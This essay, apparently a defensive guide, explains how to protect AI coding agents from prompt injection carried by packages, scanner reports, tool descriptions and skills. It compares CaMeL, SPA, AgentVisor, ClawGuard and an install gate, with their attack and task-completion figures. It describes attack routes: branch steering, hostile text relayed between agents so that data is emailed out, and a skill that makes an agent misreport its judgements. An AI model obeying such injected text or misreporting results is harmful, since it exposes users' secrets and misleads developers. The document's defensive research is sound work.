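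Suppose a filter removes 80% of hostile texts and a trained model resists 90% of those it reads. If the two fail independently, the share of attacks that succeed is

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

or 2%, which is much better than either defence alone. But the same text may well defeat both. If every text that would fool the model also got past the filter, 10% of attacks would succeed and the filter would have added nothing. An adaptive attacker looks for exactly those texts. When Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors, their attacks still got past all of them and the model as well.

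Partial protection is more useful against an attacker who can't tailor the text to each victim, and stopping half the attacks may then prevent more than half the harm. Someone who publishes a hostile package reaches many agents with different models and defences, and each agent that resists may warn its developer. One warning can be enough to get the package removed for everyone, as when Nutrient received a suspicious Sentry alert and reported the packages behind it to npm.

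The best defences to add are those that fail for different reasons from the existing ones. A second detector trained on similar examples will probably miss many of the same texts as the first. A scanner that returns a score instead of a quotation removes the text, and a rule in ordinary software that forbids the agent from sending files to unknown addresses applies however persuasive the text is.

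## Defences that limit what the agent can do

An agent that reads enough text from strangers will probably obey a hostile instruction eventually. Developers can reduce the harm this causes by limiting what the agent can do. An agent that can't read passwords can't send them to an attacker. If a program outside the model blocks unapproved packages, the agent can't install one even if hostile text leads it to try.

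Someone has to set such limits well, though, and they also stop the agent from doing some of its ordinary work.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison warns against giving one agent three things: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send data out. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three. Almost any web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image.

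GitHub's MCP server met all three conditions on its own when Willison wrote about it in June 2025. It could read public issues filed by strangers, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed what it had read. More often, the conditions come from separate tools. A developer might connect a scanner that quotes package documentation to an agent that can already access files and run shell commands. Each tool may be reasonable alone, but no vendor controls the combination.

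A coding agent that adds a date library normally meets all three conditions. The developer can remove any of them, at a cost.

The developer can remove the agent's access to private data by running it in a container that holds the project but no passwords. The agent can still write and test the date code, but it can't publish the application or query the real database. The source code may itself be private, and the agent can't work without it.

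Removing untrusted content is harder, because the agent would have to do without web pages, bug reports and the library's documentation. If the scanner returns only scores, its output is no longer a source of untrusted text, but the library's code still is.

To limit where the agent can send data, the developer can block all network connections except those the task needs, such as connections to the registry, the scanner and the model's provider. The agent then can't look things up on the web. The permitted connections can still leak data, so ordinary software should also check that each scanner query contains only a package name, an ecosystem and a version.

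For the date library, restricting the network is probably the least disruptive of the three, because the task needs few outside addresses. According to Willison, companies whose products had this problem usually chose the same remedy.

The three conditions describe theft, but an agent can do other damage without meeting them all. For example, it can delete files or install malware without access to private data. Once a malicious package runs, its code can use whatever permissions the installation has, even if the model follows no further instructions. The developer therefore has to limit what the package's code can do, as well as what the agent can do.

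### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the actions, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Researchers at Google DeepMind found a weakness in this design and built CaMeL (2025) to fix it.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the gap with an example. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's email address from some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes could make that model return the attacker's address instead. The agent would then carry out the steps the user wanted but send the document to the attacker.

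CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from. For the date library, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the developer's request and writes a short program. The program queries the scanner, installs the library if the status is "clean", and otherwise tells the developer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the scanner's report without showing it to the privileged model.
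3. If the program needs a fact from free text, the quarantined model extracts it in a specified format.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may receive it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules written in code. One rule might allow a version number from the developer or the scanner, but not one from the library's documentation.

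A request in the scanner's report to upload a private file has no effect, because the program has no upload step and the model that wrote the program never sees the request. The report can still determine which of the existing steps runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering". The developer wants the report to have some of this influence, since a warning should prevent the installation, but a false "clean" status leads to an installation in the same way.

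Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL. Most of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). These were standard AgentDojo attacks, but CaMeL also did best overall when Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with attacks adapted to each one.

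In Ma and colleagues' test, CaMeL also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of five models. In two papers about rival designs, agents using CaMeL completed only about 30% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports nearly the same result for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

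CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models and 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to plan before seeing any data. Suppose the scanner reports that the date library is safe but needs a newer version of another package. An ordinary agent would add a step to update that package, but an agent using CaMeL can do so only if its program already allowed for it. The model also has to write code to process each tool's output without having seen an example, so the researchers had to describe every output format in advance.

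These figures measure only the effect of the fixed program, because the team ran CaMeL without any rules about values. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's rules halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. Bob's document depends on those rules for protection, so a developer who leaves them off to complete more tasks reopens the gap that CaMeL was designed to close.

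Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's label tracking. CaMeL updates a value's label when a program changes the value, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. The team built an alternative with computer-checked proofs that its labels follow the data correctly. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without rules, and resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs. The proofs cover only the tracking, so a badly chosen rule can still let an attack through.

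Another limitation is that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to state requirements about a whole run, for example that the agent must eventually tell the developer about every package it rejected.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents, all using CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the records, which contained a hostile instruction, and another put the summary into a written request to a third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the data to an outside address. In the team's larger test, all the attacks that still succeeded worked this way, and none succeeded once the agents passed outside data separately from instructions. A coding agent that takes written advice from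 an AI scanner could have the same problem, much as Sentry's Seer passed on a planted fix.

### SPA: agents that remember earlier requests

A developer might ask an agent on Monday to compare date libraries, then tell it on Tuesday to install the one it recommended. An ordinary agent may still have Monday's scanner reports, including any hostile text in them, in its context or memory.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies planning before reading to agents of this kind. For each request, a model writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Software checks the whole plan before any tool runs, and ends the request if the plan breaks a rule. SPA then stores the results with their labels. On later requests, the planning model sees a description of an earlier result but not the result itself. Only the running plan can retrieve the result, which keeps its original labels.

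Each value has a confidentiality label *C*, for how secret it is, and an integrity label *I*, for how far the system trusts it. When a step combines values *a* and *b*, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

*C* = max(*C*ₐ, *C*ᵦ)

*I* = min(*I*ₐ, *I*ᵦ)

SPA lets a tool receive data only if the tool is allowed to see data that secret and the data is trusted enough for that tool. Suppose integrity is either 0 or 1, and the installer requires 1. The library's name came from the developer and has integrity 1, but the version number came from the library's documentation and has integrity 0. The install command uses both, so its integrity is min(1, 0) = 0, and SPA rejects the plan.

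Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on a version that spreads each task over several requests.

| Test | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request per task | Fixed plan only | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request per task | Fixed plan and labels | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests per task | Fixed plan only | 62.5% | 0.3% |
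| Several requests per task | Fixed plan and labels | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The fixed plan seems to have provided most of the security. In the first test, the labels stopped the four attacks out of 949 that still succeeded, but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Rejections usually happened because a plan passed one tool's output to a more sensitive tool.

The same thing happens when an agent installs the version a scanner recommends. Whoever sets up SPA could mark the scanner as trusted so that such plans pass, but plans based on a false verdict from the scanner would then pass too.

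The second test shows little about attacks that wait for a later request, because the attack evidently wasn't good at exploiting stored text, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge. Its success rate rose only to 0.6% when they let the planning model read the stored results in full, without labels. They also tried hiding tool descriptions from the planning model, which would protect it from poisoned descriptions, but about three quarters of those runs failed because the software couldn't match the plan to the available tools.

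### AgentVisor and ClawGuard: checking each call

CaMeL and SPA prevent the planning model from reading tool outputs. Two designs from April 2026 let the agent read tool outputs and plan as usual, but they check each tool call before it runs.

ClawGuard, from Zhao and colleagues, limits an agent's tool calls with rules about commands, files and network addresses. The agent's model drafts the rules from the user's request before it reads any outside text, and the user can correct them. An operator can add fixed rules that override the others. Ordinary software then checks each call against the rules and allows or blocks it. If no rule applies, the software asks the user.

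For the date library, the rules might allow the agent to edit the project, run `npm install` and contact the registry, but block access to the folder that holds private keys. The software would then stop the agent from reading a key, even if a scanner's report had led the model to try. But a rule that allows `npm install` for any package also allows the agent to install a malicious one.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to check the agent's proposed tool calls. This model checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether the arguments match what the user asked for. It receives the request, the proposed call and short summaries of earlier results, but not the outside text. If a call fails a check, the model returns the reason and the agent revises the call once.

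| | AgentVisor | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the decision | A second language model | Ordinary software, using rules that a model drafts |
| What it examines | The purpose and arguments of a call | Commands, file paths and network addresses |
| What happens to a suspicious call | The agent revises it | The software blocks it or asks the user |
| Attack success rate | 45.1% to 0.7% | 37.9% to 10.5% |
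| Ordinary tasks | 85% completed with or without it | 12.6% fewer completed if the user approves nothing |
| Other cost | About 1.4 times as long per task | About 5% more text for the model to process |

The attack success rates for AgentVisor and ClawGuard don't show which design is better, because they come from different tests. AgentVisor's figures are for the strongest of seven fixed attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo. ClawGuard's are averages over five models for attacks that mostly used poisoned tool descriptions, which are harder for models to resist.

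AgentVisor can judge whether an unusual request makes sense, but its checker is a model that an attacker may be able to mislead. The summaries the checker reads could also carry hostile wording if the software that writes them is poorly designed. By default, AgentVisor runs the revised call without checking it again. Ying and colleagues tried to mislead the checker with text addressed to it, and the attack failed, but they didn't test an attacker who searched systematically for wording that worked.

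Revising suspicious calls instead of only blocking them makes agents much more useful. In one comparison, agents under indirect attack completed 66.7% of their users' tasks when AgentVisor used revision, and 13.3% when it only blocked calls.

ClawGuard's results depend on how the user responds to approval requests. Agents kept 87.4% of their normal completion rate when the software refused every request, and 95.1% when users could approve up to three actions per task. On repairs to real software projects, the figures were 94.9% and 98.8%. But in the security tests, Zhao and colleagues refused every request. A developer who approves three actions may get the higher completion rate without the measured security, because one of those actions could be the attacker's.

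Some attacks also got past ClawGuard because they didn't need a forbidden action. In six attacks that succeeded even against GPT-5.4, hostile text in a skill (a file of instructions for the agent) changed how the agent judged or wrote something. One told it to give certain websites a high score without reviewing them. An agent that misreports a scanner's verdict would be equally hard to detect with such rules.

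### Checking and containing an installation

An install gate applies the same idea to packages. PMG, a free program from SafeDep, runs when a developer or an agent uses npm, pip or several other installers. The agent gives its usual install command, and PMG checks each package, including indirect dependencies, against SafeDep's malware data before any of the package's code runs.

*What If npm install Could Say No?*, a 2026 talk by SafeDep engineer Bansal, describes further protections in PMG. One is a waiting period, which Bansal illustrates with the axios attack. The attacker published a harmless version of `plain-crypto-js` about 18 hours before the malicious one, so the package already had a short, clean history. A seven-day wait would still have kept out the malicious version. PMG also records every installation, so a company can find the affected computers if a package is later identified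 as malware.

The remaining protection is a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on the computer. Blocking every install script would break packages that need to compile a component. PMG can instead run scripts with access to the project but not to private keys, cloud credentials or the files that start programs automatically. Bansal's list covers files, but the package in Nutrient's Sentry alert was written to send environment variables. A developer should also start the sandbox without passwords in the environment and keep them out of the project folder.

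PMG's sandbox was still optional at the time of the talk, and SafeDep says it isn't available on Windows. According to SafeDep's *Developer Security*, a private package that isn't in the malware database passes the check. Speed is also a problem because PMG has to contact SafeDep's service about each package, and Bansal expects developers to remove a tool that adds three seconds or more to an installation. SafeDep hasn't published figures on how much malware PMG stops.

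A gate also protects only the installations that go through it. A company can close other routes by letting the agent's computer download packages only through the gate, as with GitHub's package firewall.

### A design for the date library

A developer could combine these measures without adopting CaMeL or SPA in full. The scanner would return the package's name and version, a status from a fixed list, a score and a few finding codes. Before the response reaches the model, ordinary software would reject any other field, any value outside its permitted range, and any name or version that doesn't match the query, so the package's author couldn't use free text to give the model instructions.

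The gate would query the scanner itself for every package the installer chose, whether or not the agent had done so. It would allow a package only if the status was "analysed, nothing found" and the version was at least seven days old. It would block the installation if the scanner failed to respond or hadn't finished its analysis. A person would have to approve any exception to the waiting period, for example to fix a serious known flaw.

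In the earlier hypothetical case, 28% of malicious packages got through, mostly because the agent didn't always call the scanner. If the gate calls the scanner for every package, only the 10% that the scanner misses get through.

The scanner may wrongly clear those packages because their malware is new or because text in the package misled its model. The waiting period gives other people time to find some of them. If they found 70% within seven days, 3% would still pass:

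0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

The 70% is invented, and the real share would be lower for malware that stays inactive for weeks.

The sandbox limits what the packages the agent installs can do. Both the installation and the project's tests have to run inside it, because some malicious packages run only when the application loads them. If the container holds no passwords and can connect only to the registry, such a package would have little to steal and no obvious place to send it. The package could still alter the project's code, which could later run on the company's servers, where there are passwords. Someone therefore has to review the changes before they leave the container.

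The gate's rules can also become too loose over time. A developer who is tired of blocked installations might approve every package from one publisher, and an attacker who later took over that publisher's account could get malicious packages through the gate. It is safer to approve a single version for a limited time.

### Human approval and official guidance

Most of these designs rely on a person to decide cases that software can't. Willison worries about approval fatigue, in which people who see constant requests start accepting all of them. Even experts make such mistakes. In 2025, the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

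An agent that asks a developer for approval 50 times a day makes 12,500 requests over 250 working days. If one of them is hostile, the developer has to notice it after thousands of harmless ones. Requiring approval only for exceptions might reduce this to a few requests a week, which a person has time to read.

The gate should write the request from its own data, such as the package's name, age and publisher, and the rule it failed, because an explanation from the agent could repeat the attacker's argument. The request should also include the full arguments of the call, because a shortened view can hide a private key, as it did in Invariant Labs' test with Cursor.

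The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them, and validate the results before passing them to the model. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025) to give models only the access they need and to require human approval for high-risk actions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and advised them to limit its consequences with safeguards outside the model.

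This advice is sound but general. It leaves out which install commands are high-risk and how many approval requests a person can handle before they stop reading them.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan suits a request to add a named library, because the developer has already chosen the main action. For other requests, such as following a library's upgrade guide, the main action depends on outside text, so nobody can write the full plan before reading it.

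Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three designs that restrict an agent's actions, even on tasks where the user had left the choice of action to outside text. For many of these tasks, though, Progent and DRIFT permitted only actions that read data, so an agent could read a to-do list but not carry it out.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers who propose designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, in exchange for more security.

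A developer could split the work of following an upgrade guide between two agents. The first, without passwords or network access, would read the guide and list the recommended changes. The developer would check the list, and the second agent would make the approved changes without reading the guide. Any unfamiliar package recommended in the guide would appear on the list and still have to pass the gate. But the developer would have to know enough to question it, and people often ask an agent to follow a guide because they don't want to read it themselves.
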